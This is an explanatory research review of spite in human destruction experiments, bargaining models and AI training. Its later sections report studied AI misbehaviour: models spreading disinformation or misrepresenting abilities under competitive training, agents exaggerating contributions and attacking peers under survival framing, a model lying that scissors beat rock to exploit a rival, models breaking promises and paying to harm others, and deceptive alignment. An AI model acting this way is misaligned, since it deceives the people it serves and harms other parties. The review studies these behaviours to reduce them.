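Destruction rates in the experiments described so far range from zero to about 80 percent, and the experiments often had fewer than 200 participants. Karakostas and colleagues pooled 95 studies, with 24,086 participants in 38 countries, to see how common destruction is overall. They also analyzed money-burning and joy-of-destruction games separately, using 51 studies with about 16,800 participants.

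### Pooling the studies

Karakostas and colleagues searched for English-language economics papers from 2000 to 2020. They kept experiments that paid people real money, did not deceive them, and let them reduce someone else's income when a selfish player would not. They left out ultimatum games, where the number of rejections depends on what proposers offer, and second-price auctions, where people often overbid by mistake. When a paper lacked the necessary figures, they asked its authors for the data, and 60 of the 76 groups they contacted sent it.

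Researchers measured destruction by its frequency and its rate. Suppose 100 players can each destroy up to €10, and 30 of them destroy €5 each. The destruction frequency is 30 percent, because players used 30 of their 100 opportunities to destroy. The destruction rate is 15 percent, because they destroyed €150 of a possible €1,000.

The table shows the average for each type of game. Each treatment counts once, or several times if it has different types of player, such as rich and poor.

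| Type of game | Treatments | Destruction frequency | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendettas | 16 | 60% | 51% |
| Contests with sabotage | 43 | 48% | 15% |
| First-strike and mobbing games | 12 | 39% | 39% |
| Joy of destruction | 82 | 34% | 29% |
| Choices between allocations | 18 | 25% | 21% |
| Money burning | 129 | 23% | 16% |
| Social dilemmas with counter-punishment | 46 | 14% | 6% |
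| All games | 346 | 30% | 20% |

(The treatment counts are for frequency; slightly fewer treatments had data on the rate.)

Some of these figures include self-interested harm. In some of the contests, sabotaging a rival helps a player win a prize. Karakostas and colleagues subtracted the sabotage a selfish player would choose when they calculated the destruction rate, but they counted every act of sabotage in the frequency. Without the contests, the overall frequency falls from 30 to about 27 percent. In the vendetta game, stealing also improves the thief's own chance of winning, and the figure for that game comes from only three studies.

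The low figure for social dilemmas comes from games in which people work on a joint project, punish each other, and can then punish again. Karakostas and colleagues suggest that the project encourages players to think about cooperating, while a burning game draws their attention to harm.

### An average with a wide spread

When Karakostas and colleagues gave more weight to more precise results, the overall frequency of destruction was 29 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 27 to 32 percent. That interval describes the uncertainty about the average, not the range of results to expect from the next experiment.

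The random-effects meta-analysis assumes that each treatment has its own true frequency, scattered around a mean. For published joy-of-destruction games the mean is 30 percent, and the estimated variance of the true frequencies is 0.03, which makes their standard deviation about 17 percentage points. If they follow a bell curve, about a third of them lie below 13 percent or above 47 percent. By the usual measure, real differences between treatments, rather than chance, account for more than 99 percent of the variation.

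Destruction rates vary so much between treatments that large experiments get little more weight in the average than small ones. The standard formula weights each treatment by 1 divided by the sum of its own sampling variance and the variance between treatments. At a destruction rate of 30 percent, a treatment with 500 people gets only about 12 percent more weight than one with 50. The average therefore depends heavily on which treatments researchers chose to run.

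### What changes the rate in burning games

Karakostas and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature of an experiment affects the rate of destruction when the other recorded features are the same. The next table gives their estimates for money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, in percentage points. Estimates in parentheses are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

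| Feature | Change in frequency | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying costs money | −6 | (−1) |
| Players meet only once | +13 | +8 |
| Fair procedure for setting incomes | −9 | (+2) |
| Third parties can see the choice | −20 | (−11) |
| The victim can see the choice | (−3) | (0) |
| The victim belongs to another group | (+5) | (+5) |
| An authority presses players to destroy | +23 | +25 |
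| Online instead of in a laboratory | +17 | +13 |
| In the field instead of in a laboratory | +20 | +9 |
| Published study | −6 | −11 |

Charging people to destroy has a smaller effect than one might expect if they destroyed mainly because it was free. However, prices took such different forms that Karakostas and colleagues could only compare free destruction with paid destruction, so their estimate doesn't show how raising the price from, say, 0.1 to 0.5 affects how often people destroy.

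People destroy more when they meet only once, which makes sense if the fear of retaliation restrains them in longer games.

The procedure counts as fair if everyone starts with the same income or earns the same return on effort. Grosch and Rau (2017), in *Do Discriminatory Pay Regimes Unleash Antisocial Behavior?*, tested the effect of fairness while holding inequality constant. They had 252 students at the University of Göttingen count zeros in grids of numbers. In every treatment, half the students earned nothing, a quarter earned €5 and a quarter earned €15. In one treatment, performance alone determined each student's pay. In another, a random draw first excluded half the students from any pay, however well they worked. Each student then received six canteen vouchers and could destroy a partner's vouchers for free. Some vouchers were also destroyed at random, which helped hide deliberate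 destruction.

Unpaid students destroyed significantly more vouchers than paid ones when a random draw had excluded them, but not when everyone had competed on equal terms. The difference came from students who had worked well enough to deserve pay but received none. These students destroyed less in a third treatment, where chance decided everyone's pay, so bad luck alone does not explain their anger.

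The estimated effects of observation and authority look large but are based on few treatments. Of the 346 treatments in the full set, only four let third parties observe the choice and only seven involved pressure from an authority. The authority result depends mostly on a single study by Karakostas and Zizzo.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people destroy less when others can see what they do. In the group experiments by Bauer and colleagues, 13 percent of students destroyed a peaceful partner's money when nobody in their group would learn of it, and 7 percent did when the others would see. In an experiment by Vorlaufer with 480 people in rural Namibia, which Jeon and Mago describe, 15.8 percent destroyed when they had to tell the experimenter their choice in person. The rate was 29.8 percent when the experimenter could identify them but the other participants could not, and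 19.4 percent when neither could. If being watched were all that held people back, the last rate should have been the highest of the three.

Karakostas and colleagues take the higher rates in the field and online as a sign that laboratory experiments do not exaggerate destructiveness. Careless answers could also explain the higher rates. In a yes-or-no game, someone who answers at random destroys half the time, so if a fifth of participants did this and 10 percent of the rest chose to destroy, the measured rate would be 18 percent. Carelessness seems to explain little of the destruction in at least one large online sample. When Bauer and colleagues dropped the fifth of their participants who had failed an attention check, the rate fell only from 3.3 to 2.8 percent.

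Destruction rates also depend on how researchers ask players for their decisions. Rates were 11 points higher when players said in advance what they would do in each possible situation than when they responded to one that had actually arisen. Using real instead of hypothetical money seems to matter less. Jeon and Mago report that it reduced destruction only slightly when Masclet and Rebière compared the two.

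### Two unexpected results

Karakostas and colleagues expected people to destroy more when chance or the experimenter had made them poorer than their victim. In the burning games, the estimated effect of this disadvantage on how often people destroyed was less than 1 percentage point, but the true effect could be anywhere from a decrease of about 9 points to an increase of about 10.

This is weak evidence against envy, because whether players start equal also largely determines whether a game counts as joy of destruction or money burning. The two types of game differ in other ways, and the regression cannot fully separate the effects of those differences from the effect of inequality. Richer players may also be less likely to attack, which gives poorer ones less to retaliate against. Envy could also matter only to some people. In Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago's American experiment, inequality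 increased destruction among Republicans but not among Democrats. Experiments that vary only inequality, like several described earlier, provide better evidence about envy.

In joy-of-destruction games, the weighted frequency of destruction was 30 percent in published treatments and 42 percent in unpublished ones. The published record therefore does not seem to exaggerate destruction, although this comparison includes only unpublished work that someone wrote up and made available. Studies that found nothing and never became a working paper are missing from both groups.

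### Scarce pasture in Namibia

Field experiments can test whether people's circumstances affect how destructive they are. In *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013) ran a joy-of-destruction game with 120 people from livestock-herding communities in southern Namibia. Half lived where the land produces 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare in a season, and half where it produces less than 100. All were Nama and lived in the same constituency, and the difference in yield comes mainly from the soil. Each had 10 Namibian dollars, about a quarter of a day's wage, and could pay 1 to remove 5 from an anonymous partner.

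In the area with scarce pasture, 40 percent paid to destroy, compared with 23 percent in the other area. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04 on a one-sided test). Prediger and colleagues checked that herd size, their measure of income, did not explain the difference. But they compared only two areas, which may differ in ways that nobody measured.

The participants also said whether they expected their partner to destroy. The reported percentages imply the following numbers:

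| | Scarce pasture | Better pasture |
|---|---|---|
| Expected an attack and destroyed | 14 of 15 | 11 of 16 |
| Expected no attack and destroyed | 10 of 45 | 3 of 44 |

Almost the same number of people expected an attack in each area, so greater fear does not explain the difference. People in the poorer area were more likely to destroy whether or not they expected an attack. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people who compete for grazing land come to see a stranger as a rival. If so, they destroy because they care about their relative position, rather than out of pure spite.

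The journal version, *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior* (2014), links the behavior to long-term exposure to scarcity. Jeon and Mago describe a similar result from the Zaatari refugee camp in Jordan, where Saleh found more destruction among Syrian refugees in districts with fewer facilities. The refugees also destroyed more money when it belonged to someone from another district.

### Following others against a minority

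Across the burning games, the estimated effect of facing an outsider is about 5 points, but this estimate is statistically uncertain. It combines groups that experimenters invented with groups that have a history of hostility. In *Social contagion of ethnic hostility*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2018) studied a group with such a history, the Roma minority in Slovakia. Their participants were adolescents from schools in the east of the country. Prejudice against Roma there is substantial and has been growing, according to the Max Planck Society's *Hostility towards minorities can be contagious*.

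In one experiment, adolescents could pay to harm someone who was either Roma or from their own ethnic group. Before choosing, they saw peers behave either destructively or peacefully in the same task. Those who saw peaceful peers treated the two groups alike. Seeing destructive peers made adolescents more destructive, and this effect was more than twice as large when the victim was Roma.

If the researchers had shown participants only peaceful peers, they would have found no ethnic hostility. They also asked how acceptable it was to destroy someone's money. Participants did not generally consider it more acceptable to harm Roma, but their judgments about Roma depended more on the social context. Group-specific spite may therefore not show until other people seem to approve of it. Some of the adolescents may only have been conforming, but conformity alone does not explain why they followed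 their peers more readily when the victim was Roma.

### Why 30 percent of choices is not 30 percent of people

The overall frequency of 30 percent is the share of choices that were destructive, so it could mean that 30 percent of people always destroy or that everyone does so three times in ten. It also averages over treatments that researchers designed to provoke destruction by hiding who did it, paying people unfairly or having an authority press them to destroy.

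Many of the choices also have motives other than spite. In the student experiment by Bauer and colleagues, each player had €10 and could pay 50 cents to destroy €5 of a partner's money. The students chose whether to destroy if the partner did, if the partner did not, and if they didn't know. Among those deciding alone, only 4 percent destroyed when they knew the partner had not. The average over all three choices was 20 percent, so the other two averaged about 28 percent. The price and the students were the same throughout, so most of this destruction depended on what the partner had done or might do.

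The Namibian destruction rate also falls, from 32 percent (38 of 120 participants) to 11 percent (13 participants), if we count only those who destroyed money without expecting an attack. Participants also played a game in groups of three, in which each dollar they gave to a common project paid 50 cents to every member. A linearly spiteful player would give nothing, since each dollar given costs the giver a net 50 cents and makes the other two richer. Only one of the 38 who had paid to destroy gave nothing. On average, those 38 gave 51 percent of their money, and the other participants gave 43 percent.

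Participants also gave less if they had already played the destruction game, averaging $3.86 compared with $5.30 for those who had not. The destruction game may make people more hostile or suspicious, in which case it creates some of the attitude it is supposed to measure.

Spite can be more common than destruction, because spiteful people may not destroy if it is expensive, if they would feel guilty, or if they have nothing against their partner. The rate of destruction can therefore overestimate one kind of spite and underestimate another.

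### No standard human rate

Human behavior varies too much to provide a single benchmark, even when the price of destruction is the same. In each of the following cases, people could pay 0.2 for each unit they destroyed, and both players started with the same amount.

| People and situation | Share who destroyed |
|---|---|
| Slovak adults, passive partner, option to help | 3.3% |
| Slovak adults, partner known to have been peaceful | 13% |
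| Namibians with better pasture, partner choosing at the same time | 23% |
| Namibians with scarce pasture, partner choosing at the same time | 40% |

An AI agent that destroyed in 10 percent of its choices would seem nasty beside the first group and gentle beside the last.

Both Slovak figures come from large samples recruited to resemble the country's adult population. Bauer and colleagues thought the option to help might explain why the first is so much lower, because people who are offered only a way to harm can infer that harm is expected. They tested this with another 808 people, all with passive partners. Destruction was 4 percent without the option to help and 3.2 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether the partner is passive may therefore matter more, since someone who could have attacked may still seem like an opponent even after choosing not to.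 The samples also came from different years and survey companies, which could also contribute to the gap.

Small changes to the setting can also nearly eliminate destruction. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Blackwell and Diamond in which 22 percent of participants destroyed money in the ordinary game, but nobody did after the players had hugged. In another, by Müller, Schwieren and Spitzer, destruction fell almost to zero when the instructions described the money as the group's common property.

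A useful human comparison for any agent has to come from people playing the same game, with the same price, instructions and information about the partner. The choice of people also matters. In the burning games, destruction rates were about 6 percentage points lower in the Americas than in Europe, even after Karakostas and colleagues accounted for the other differences they recorded. They call for more laboratory experiments based on a few standard designs, so that researchers can compare the results.

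## What spite adds to bargaining between rational opponents

Fearon's model of war, in which two sides divide a prize or fight over it, does not include spite, but adding it takes only a few lines of algebra. Anyone who knows both players' spite weights can then calculate how much harder spite makes it for them to agree.

### The bargaining range with spite

As before, the prize is worth 1, A wins a fight with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides cA and cB. Their spite weights are sA and sB. If they agree on a share z for A, B gets 1 − z, and A's utility is

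z − sA(1 − z)

If they fight, A gets p − cA on average and B gets 1 − p − cB, so A's utility is

(p − cA) − sA(1 − p − cB)

A settles if the first expression is at least as large as the second. Collecting the terms in z gives A's limit:

z ≥ p − (cA − sA·cB)/(1 + sA)

The same steps for B give

z ≤ p + (cB − sB·cA)/(1 + sB)

Subtracting A's limit from B's gives the width of the bargaining range:

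(cA + cB)(1 − sA·sB)/((1 + sA)(1 + sB))

With both weights at zero, these are Fearon's original limits. The table shows what happens with p = 0.5 and both costs at 0.1.

| Spite weights | Least A accepts | Most B lets A have | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A 0.25, B 0 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Both 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Both 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Both 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

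Spite changes A's limit in two ways. A now takes pleasure in B's losses from a fight, which reduces A's cost of fighting from 0.1 to 0.075. A also values its share more because B doesn't get it. Each unit of the prize is worth 1.25 to A, so a share of only 0.06 offsets the remaining cost of 0.075.

If both sides know all the numbers and can divide the prize freely, spite eliminates the bargaining range only when sA·sB reaches 1. When both weights are 1, each side cares only about its lead over the other, and no deal can improve both leads. Few pairs of people are likely to be that hostile. Two opponents with weights of 0.9, the upper limit for Levine's most spiteful group, would still have a range about 0.01 wide. Two rivals who like both money and being ahead always have weights below 1, so they can also find a deal.

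The other way spite alone can cause a war is by making one side want more than the whole prize. Suppose A has an 80 percent chance of winning, and fighting would cost A 0.05 and B 0.6. A fight leaves B with −0.4 on average, which is worse than giving up the whole prize. If A's spite weight is 0.7, A gets a utility of 1 from taking the whole prize and 1.03 from fighting, so A fights. B would rather give up the prize and add 0.02 of its own, which would be enough to prevent the fight, but it may have nothing to add.

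The derivation assumes that utility is linear, so each unit the other side loses is worth the same however much it has already lost. This may overstate the effect of spite in very destructive wars, since Abbink and de Haan's subjects showed no pure nastiness when a strike would ruin the victim. The derivation also holds the weights fixed, but a vengeful agent's weights would change. If both sides start with weights of 0, the first blows raise them to 0.5, and the rest of the war has the same odds and costs, the range shrinks from 0.20 to 0.07, which makes the war harder to end than it was to avoid.

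### Mild spite leaves less room for error

Even if spite only narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, it can lead to a fight, because the sides may misjudge each other's strength. Suppose the true odds are even, but each side has private reasons to put its own chance of winning at 58 percent. Two selfish sides can still settle, since A accepts any share above 0.48 and B lets A have up to 0.52. With spite weights of 0.25, A insists on at least 0.52 and B offers no more than 0.48, so they fight.

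The same arithmetic applies to commitment problems. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 58 percent, selfish opponents can find a division that keeps both from attacking, but opponents with spite weights of 0.25 cannot.

Spite can also make a bargainer take more risks. Suppose B's cost of fighting is either 0.1 or 0.25, with equal probability, and A makes a single demand without knowing which. B will always accept a demand for 0.6, but will accept a demand for 0.75 only if its cost is 0.25. If A is selfish, it expects 0.6 from the smaller demand and 0.575 from the larger one, so it demands 0.6. With a spite weight of 0.5, A's expected utility is 0.4 from the smaller demand and about 0.41 from the larger one, so it demands 0.75, which leads to war half the time. A prefers the larger demand once its spite weight exceeds one third.

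This war requires both spite and private information. If A knew B's cost, it would demand exactly what B would concede, and if A were selfish, it would not gamble. An investigator who found that A had been unsure of B's cost might wrongly conclude that hostility played no part. Macé and colleagues have this kind of interaction in mind when they argue that spite makes conflict more likely. In their account, agents who are unsure how the other side will bargain weigh the risk of conflict against the reward of a better deal, and spite makes conflict seem less bad and winning more valuable.

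### Spite as a commitment

A bargainer can gain from being spiteful. When only A has a spite weight of 0.25, the shares for A that both sides would accept run from 0.44 to 0.60. If the sides split the difference, A gets 0.52 instead of 0.50. But B has to know about the spite for A to gain from it. If B believes that A is selfish and offers 0.41, A will refuse, fight, and end up with 0.40 on average.

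DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, study when selection favors such preferences. In one version of their main example, two firms choose how much to produce, and each earns a profit per unit equal to 12 minus their combined output. The table shows the firms' profits, with A's first, when each firm is either selfish or has a spite weight of one third, and each knows the other's preferences.

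| | B selfish | B spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| **A selfish** | 16, 16 | 12.96, 17.28 |
| **A spiteful** | 17.28, 12.96 | 13.5, 13.5 |

Two selfish firms produce 4 units each. A spiteful firm facing a selfish one produces 4.8, because the extra output hurts its rival, and the selfish firm cuts its output to 3.6 in response. Spite raises a firm's profit whether the other firm is selfish or spiteful, so if more profitable firms replace less profitable ones, both firms end up spiteful and each earn 13.5 instead of 16. An earlier result by Alex Possajennikov implies that one third is the only stable weight on spite in this version of the game.

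All of this depends on the firms seeing each other's preferences. If A is secretly spiteful and B goes on producing 4, A produces about 4.67 and earns 15.56. As in a costly-harm game, A gives up some of its own profit (0.44) to reduce B's (by 2.67), and selection on profit would work against A.

B can also defend itself by ignoring A's preferences and always producing 4. When DiGiovanni and colleagues add agents that commit to a fixed action in this way, spite is no longer the only stable outcome. If working out the best response to each opponent lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, the only stable strategy in a single game is to always take the action that two selfish players would choose.

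Spite can return when agents play many different games, because learning a separate action for each game may take more effort than having one preference that works tolerably well in all of them. In the paper's simulations, populations became spiteful even when each player's action strongly hurt the other in only about a tenth of their games, provided that the rest were only mildly cooperative. Conversely, a small share of strongly cooperative games produced altruism. The simulations used populations of ten simple agents under an evolutionary rule, and neural network training may work quite differently. But if it works at all similarly, a few fiercely competitive tasks could have a disproportionate effect on a network's preferences.

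### Four ways training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues think training could select for spite in four ways. One is the commitment effect, in which an agent scores well because others see that it is spiteful and give in to it. They note that this only works if other agents can observe its preferences.

An agent may also learn spite because harming others directly improves its score. In the earlier game where both players start with 10, A finishes with 9 and B with 5 if only A destroys. A developer who keeps the higher scorer from each pair will keep A, while one who keeps the agents with the most money will prefer a peaceful player who finished with 10.

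Spite could also come from imitation. People often retaliate when it does them no good, and a model that learns to copy them, or to satisfy their judgments, may acquire a preference for revenge.

Finally, a useful tendency may generalize badly. Suppose agents in training learn to cooperate because each threatens to punish any betrayal forever. Nobody betrays anyone, so nobody carries out the threat, and training never corrects it for being too harsh. Macé and colleagues suspect that human vengefulness has a similar history. It probably evolved as a deterrent, yet people also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again.

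### Selection by relative performance

Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, work out how selection by relative success affects bargaining. They consider a population of n players, such as countries, whose governments imitate more successful ones. Selection depends on a player's payoff minus the average payoff of the other n − 1 players. Reducing one opponent's payoff by 1 lowers that average by 1/(n − 1), so selection favors players who act as if they had a spite weight of 1/(n − 1).

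In their model, the players also choose how much to spend on fighting. Two equally strong selfish players would each accept any share above 0.25. Selection by relative success raises this minimum to about 0.28 in a population of ten and 0.33 in a population of four. In a population of two, the minimum is 0.5, so only an equal split avoids war. If the two did fight, their combined spending would equal the value of the prize. A player offered 0.49 would still choose war, expecting to gain nothing on average, because its opponent would gain nothing either.

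Konrad and Morath (2016), in *Bargaining with incomplete information*, apply the same kind of selection to a game in which one side makes a single offer. Responders reject offers that would make them better off, and trade can fail even when the responder has no private information. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), which models an evolving ultimatum game, likewise finds that spite is harder to sustain in larger populations.

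This suggests that the size of the comparison group matters a great deal in AI training. If a developer compares each agent with the average of a thousand others, an agent hardly improves its standing by hurting one opponent. But when the developer picks the winner of each two-player match, the implied spite weight is 1, the value at which the bargaining range closes.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so y = −x and a spiteful agent's utility, x − s·y, becomes (1 + s)x. Every spite weight s ≥ 0 therefore leads to the same choices, and the game neither rewards nor penalizes spite. A model trained on such games could do equally well by learning to raise its own score or to lower its opponent's, and the difference would appear only in games where both players can gain.

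Developers have started to train language models in this way. *SPIRAL* (2025) has models play zero-sum language games against copies of themselves and reports that the reasoning skills they learn transfer to other tasks. *GameSmith* (2026) aims to scale up such training with synthesized games. Neither paper settles whether a hostile attitude transfers along with these skills.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists questions that were largely unanswered in early 2025, including whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since investigated whether reinforcement learning (training by reward) on constant-sum games makes models spiteful in general. It had not published the results when it reviewed its work for 2025.

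The published evidence on competitive training is mostly about dishonesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A simulated audience chose between competing versions, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. In one form of this training, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, and the share of its social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.0 percent. But the share of Llama's social media posts containing disinformation fell from 7.8 to 6.6 percent.

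These falsehoods harmed the audience, and the model could harm its competitor only by beating it. Both of El and Zou's training methods also relied on head-to-head winners, so the results do not show whether rewarding total sales, for example, would have made the models more honest. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a similar finding from a bidding arena. Agents that rewrote their own instructions began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts, so this kind of deception can arise from self-interest without spite.

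*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) comes closer to showing hostility between competitors. Debating agents that were told their survival was at stake exaggerated their own contributions, attacked their peers and adopted an incendiary tone. But the pressure came from instructions rather than training, and attacking a competitor is a sensible tactic for an agent trying to survive a contest. A better test would be to train two copies of a model on the same games, one for relative score and the other for absolute score, and then let each give up points to harm a stranger whose loss doesn't benefit it.

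### Training against spite

Macé and colleagues suggest other changes to training besides scoring agents on absolute performance and filtering out vengeful examples. Developers could give agents some reward for benefiting others, or search for situations that provoke an agent into conflict and penalize it for responding spitefully. They could replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, except where a safety method needs the competition, as when two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. They could also remove games in which one player does better by backing down when the other pushes harder, such as the output game and Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses.

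Some of these changes would take little effort, but developers need to know that the changes don't make models less capable. Agents will still sometimes need to punish, so Macé and colleagues also call for tests that distinguish deterrence from revenge.

The changes must also last. Macé and colleagues think they matter most if alignment fails and an AI ends up with goals its developers did not intend. If those goals grow out of motives formed early in training, developers have to predict which motives a training scheme will produce and how these will become goals. If early motives have no lasting effect, the outcome depends on what the training rewards and what neural networks learn easily. Less adversarial rewards could still help then, unless networks tend to become deceptively aligned, behaving well only to get through training while having other goals. Macé and colleagues are not confident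 that developers can reduce spite in a misaligned AI, but they see nothing that clearly rules it out.

### Would a less spiteful agent be easier to exploit?

If spite helps an agent bargain, the agent may do worse without it. In the earlier example, A's share falls from 0.52 to 0.50 when it loses its spite. That loss is small compared with the loss from a war, which would leave A with 0.40. If A would always reach a deal without spite, spite benefits it only when it adds less than a one-in-six chance of war. But an agent that often bargains with well-informed opponents might meet that condition, and its developer would then have a selfish reason to leave the spite in.

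Macé and colleagues reply that competitors will offer worse terms only if they notice the change, and they may know little about what shapes an AI's preferences. Competitors may also have committed to a bargaining strategy before the change. And if reducing spite matters most when alignment fails, the AI that gets worse terms will often be misaligned, so humans need not worry about its losses.

The argument about what competitors notice depends on how well an agent's spite is hidden. Clifton's proposal to let AI systems inspect copies of each other would remove that secrecy, making spite more valuable as a commitment. Developers who adopt the proposal would have more reason to agree on limits to spite, because two agents that put equal weight on harming each other gain no advantage over one another and have a narrower range of agreements both would accept.

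An agent may not need spite to resist exploitation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small model that was trained only to maximize its own reward and learned to exploit OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B in a game about dividing items. After about 50 training steps, the small model was starting to outscore its opponent, partly by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the items more. The same kind of training failed to teach a model to exploit an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, a method for teaching agents to cooperate without becoming easy to exploit. The most profitable response to that agent was to cooperate with it.

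GPT-OSS-120B ran with low reasoning effort, and a stronger model might not have fallen for the claim about scissors. The experiment also did not compare the cooperative agent with a spiteful one, which might have resisted exploitation just as well. But vengefulness is a crude way to sustain cooperation, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which is a reason to prefer the cooperative agent. Carefully calibrated punishment would deter defectors with less needless damage.

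## How language models behave when they can pay to harm

By late 2026, nobody seems to have published a joy-of-destruction or money-burning experiment with language models as the players. In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, people burned the money, and the language model only supplied answers. Testing a model for spite would be easy, since researchers could give it the joy-of-destruction game, vary the price of destruction, and count how often it destroys the other player's money.

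The closest experiments let models give up points to hold back a rival or pay to punish other players. Most of these studies used models from 2024 and 2025, which their developers have since replaced, so the reported rates may not apply to current models.

### Giving up points to get ahead

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested eight models for envy: GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.2, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Qwen 3. They told each model that they were scoring it out of 100 and that it could choose some of its points, with the "twist" that its choice would also affect another model's score. After the model picked one of four options, the researchers told it that the other model was ahead or behind, by a small or a large amount, and let it switch. They then told it which option the other model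 had chosen and let it switch again. The researchers made up the other model's choices, which let them test all 16 combinations of standing and choice.

They used three versions of the game. The chooser's points come first.

| Option | Constant gap | Increasing gap | Decreasing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 5, 9 |
| 2 | 4, 2 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| 3 | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 1, −2 |
| 4 | −3, −5 | −1, −6 | −3, −4 |

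A model that cares only about its own points picks option 1 every time. The name "constant gap" is a little misleading, because the two scores always differ by 2, but option 1 leaves the chooser behind and the other options leave it ahead. If the chooser moves from option 1 to option 2, it loses 1 point and the other model loses 5. The chooser therefore gives up 0.2 points for each point it removes, the same ratio as in Abbink and Herrmann's game.

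Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose option 2, which gave both players fewer points than option 1, on every turn of the constant-gap version, whoever the opponent was. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call these two models "rigid competitors" in one place and, because the models defended the choice on ethical grounds, "rigid ethicists" in another. Claude wrote that option 2 "ensures both models gain points", which is also true of option 1.

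A linearly spiteful agent picks option 2 in this version if its spite weight is between 0.2 and 1. Above 1, it would pick option 4, giving up another 7 points to remove another 7. Claude also chose option 2 in the other two versions, which narrows the range to between 0.2 and about 0.67. That range would indicate substantial spite if spite were the only possible motive.

Inequality aversion explains the same choices. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, option 1 of the constant-gap version is worth 5 − 2α and option 2 is worth 4 − 2β, so a model prefers option 2 if α exceeds β by more than 0.5. With α at 0.6 and β at zero, a model would choose option 2 in all three versions. It would be averse to being behind but place no value on harming a model that was level with it.

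An even simpler explanation may lie in the prompt, which describes an evaluation in which another model also receives a score. A model may reasonably infer that it should outscore the other. GPT-5-mini turned down option 1 because it would be "worse off comparatively", and Claude mentioned the "modest advantage" that option 2 gave it. Harming a rival to win a contest is not spite in Macé and colleagues' sense, because the harm is only a means.

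A small change to the game would remove much of this ambiguity. The model could choose between 5 points for each player and an outcome where it gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Harming the other player would still mean giving up 0.2 points for each point destroyed, but a model that dislikes inequality would choose 5 points each. Leaving out the evaluation would also weaken the contest explanation.

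Grok 3 mini provides the clearest evidence against spite. In the decreasing-gap version, it consistently chose option 1, which gave it 5 points and the other model 9. Option 2 would have given it 1 point less and the other model 8 less, so any spite weight above 0.125 should have made it choose option 2.

### Harm that may be a mistake

Llama 4 Maverick was the most destructive of the eight models. In the increasing-gap version, it started with option 2, moved to option 3 when it was behind, and finally chose option 4, losing 1 point so that the other model would lose 6. A strongly competitive player would also choose option 4, because it gives the largest lead.

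Llama also ended with option 4 in the decreasing-gap version, where rivalry cannot explain the choice because option 4 puts the chooser only 1 point ahead, while options 2 and 3 put it 3 ahead. Moving from option 3 to option 4 means giving up 4 points to remove 2 from the other player, which only an agent with a spite weight above 2 should do. But Llama gave relative performance as its aim and wrote that the other model would lose more points than it would. That is true of option 4, but Llama did not account for the larger lead it could have had with option 3 while giving up fewer points. Bad arithmetic seems a better explanation than such extreme spite.

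Other transcripts contain similar errors. In the decreasing-gap version, DeepSeek switched to option 4 after being told that its rival had chosen it. It correctly noted that the option would give it −3 and the other model −4, but then called this a 1-point difference in the other model's favor. In the constant-gap version, Qwen 3 moved from option 1 to option 3, giving up 4 points to remove 8 from the other model. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call this "spite-driven", but Qwen's stated aim was a more balanced score. Option 3 was no more balanced, since it put Qwen 2 points ahead instead of 2 behind, and option 2 would have produced the same gap while leaving Qwen with 3 more points. No constant spite weight makes option 3 the best choice in that version.

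One of the paper's envy scores, "self-first", is 0 for a model that takes as many points as it can and 1 for a model that takes as few as it can. Ramamoorthy and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign of self-interest, but by their formula a higher score means the model gave up more points.

The models also answered questionnaires about envy and took part in a simulated workplace in which other models received the credit and the promotions. In the workplace, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini appeared the most envious and Llama 4 Maverick the most collaborative. Some of the envy may simply be compliance, because the workplace prompts included an instruction not to "dismiss or deny the experience". The models' descriptions of their feelings were a poor guide to their behavior in the points game, where Llama did the most harm and Grok let its rival win.

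Models sometimes make a public promise and then break it in a way that lowers both their own payoff and the group's. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) calls this "sabotaging" and reports that in five-player games the average rate ranged from 3 percent for GPT-5 to 14 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2, with Gemini 3 Flash at 5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 13 percent.

"Sabotage" here describes the result, not the motive. In one of the games, a volunteer's dilemma, a player who volunteers gets 0, and a player who doesn't gets 1 if someone else volunteers and −5 if nobody does. A model that promises to volunteer and then backs out may be trying to get the 1. If nobody else volunteers, its selfish gamble has failed and hurt every player, including itself. Two of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, sabotaged in this game, at a rate of 10 percent each. Most of the sabotage occurred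 in two other games, and GPT-5's occurred in only one game. A model with a preference for other players' losses would have had reason to cause them in any game where it could do so at little loss to itself.

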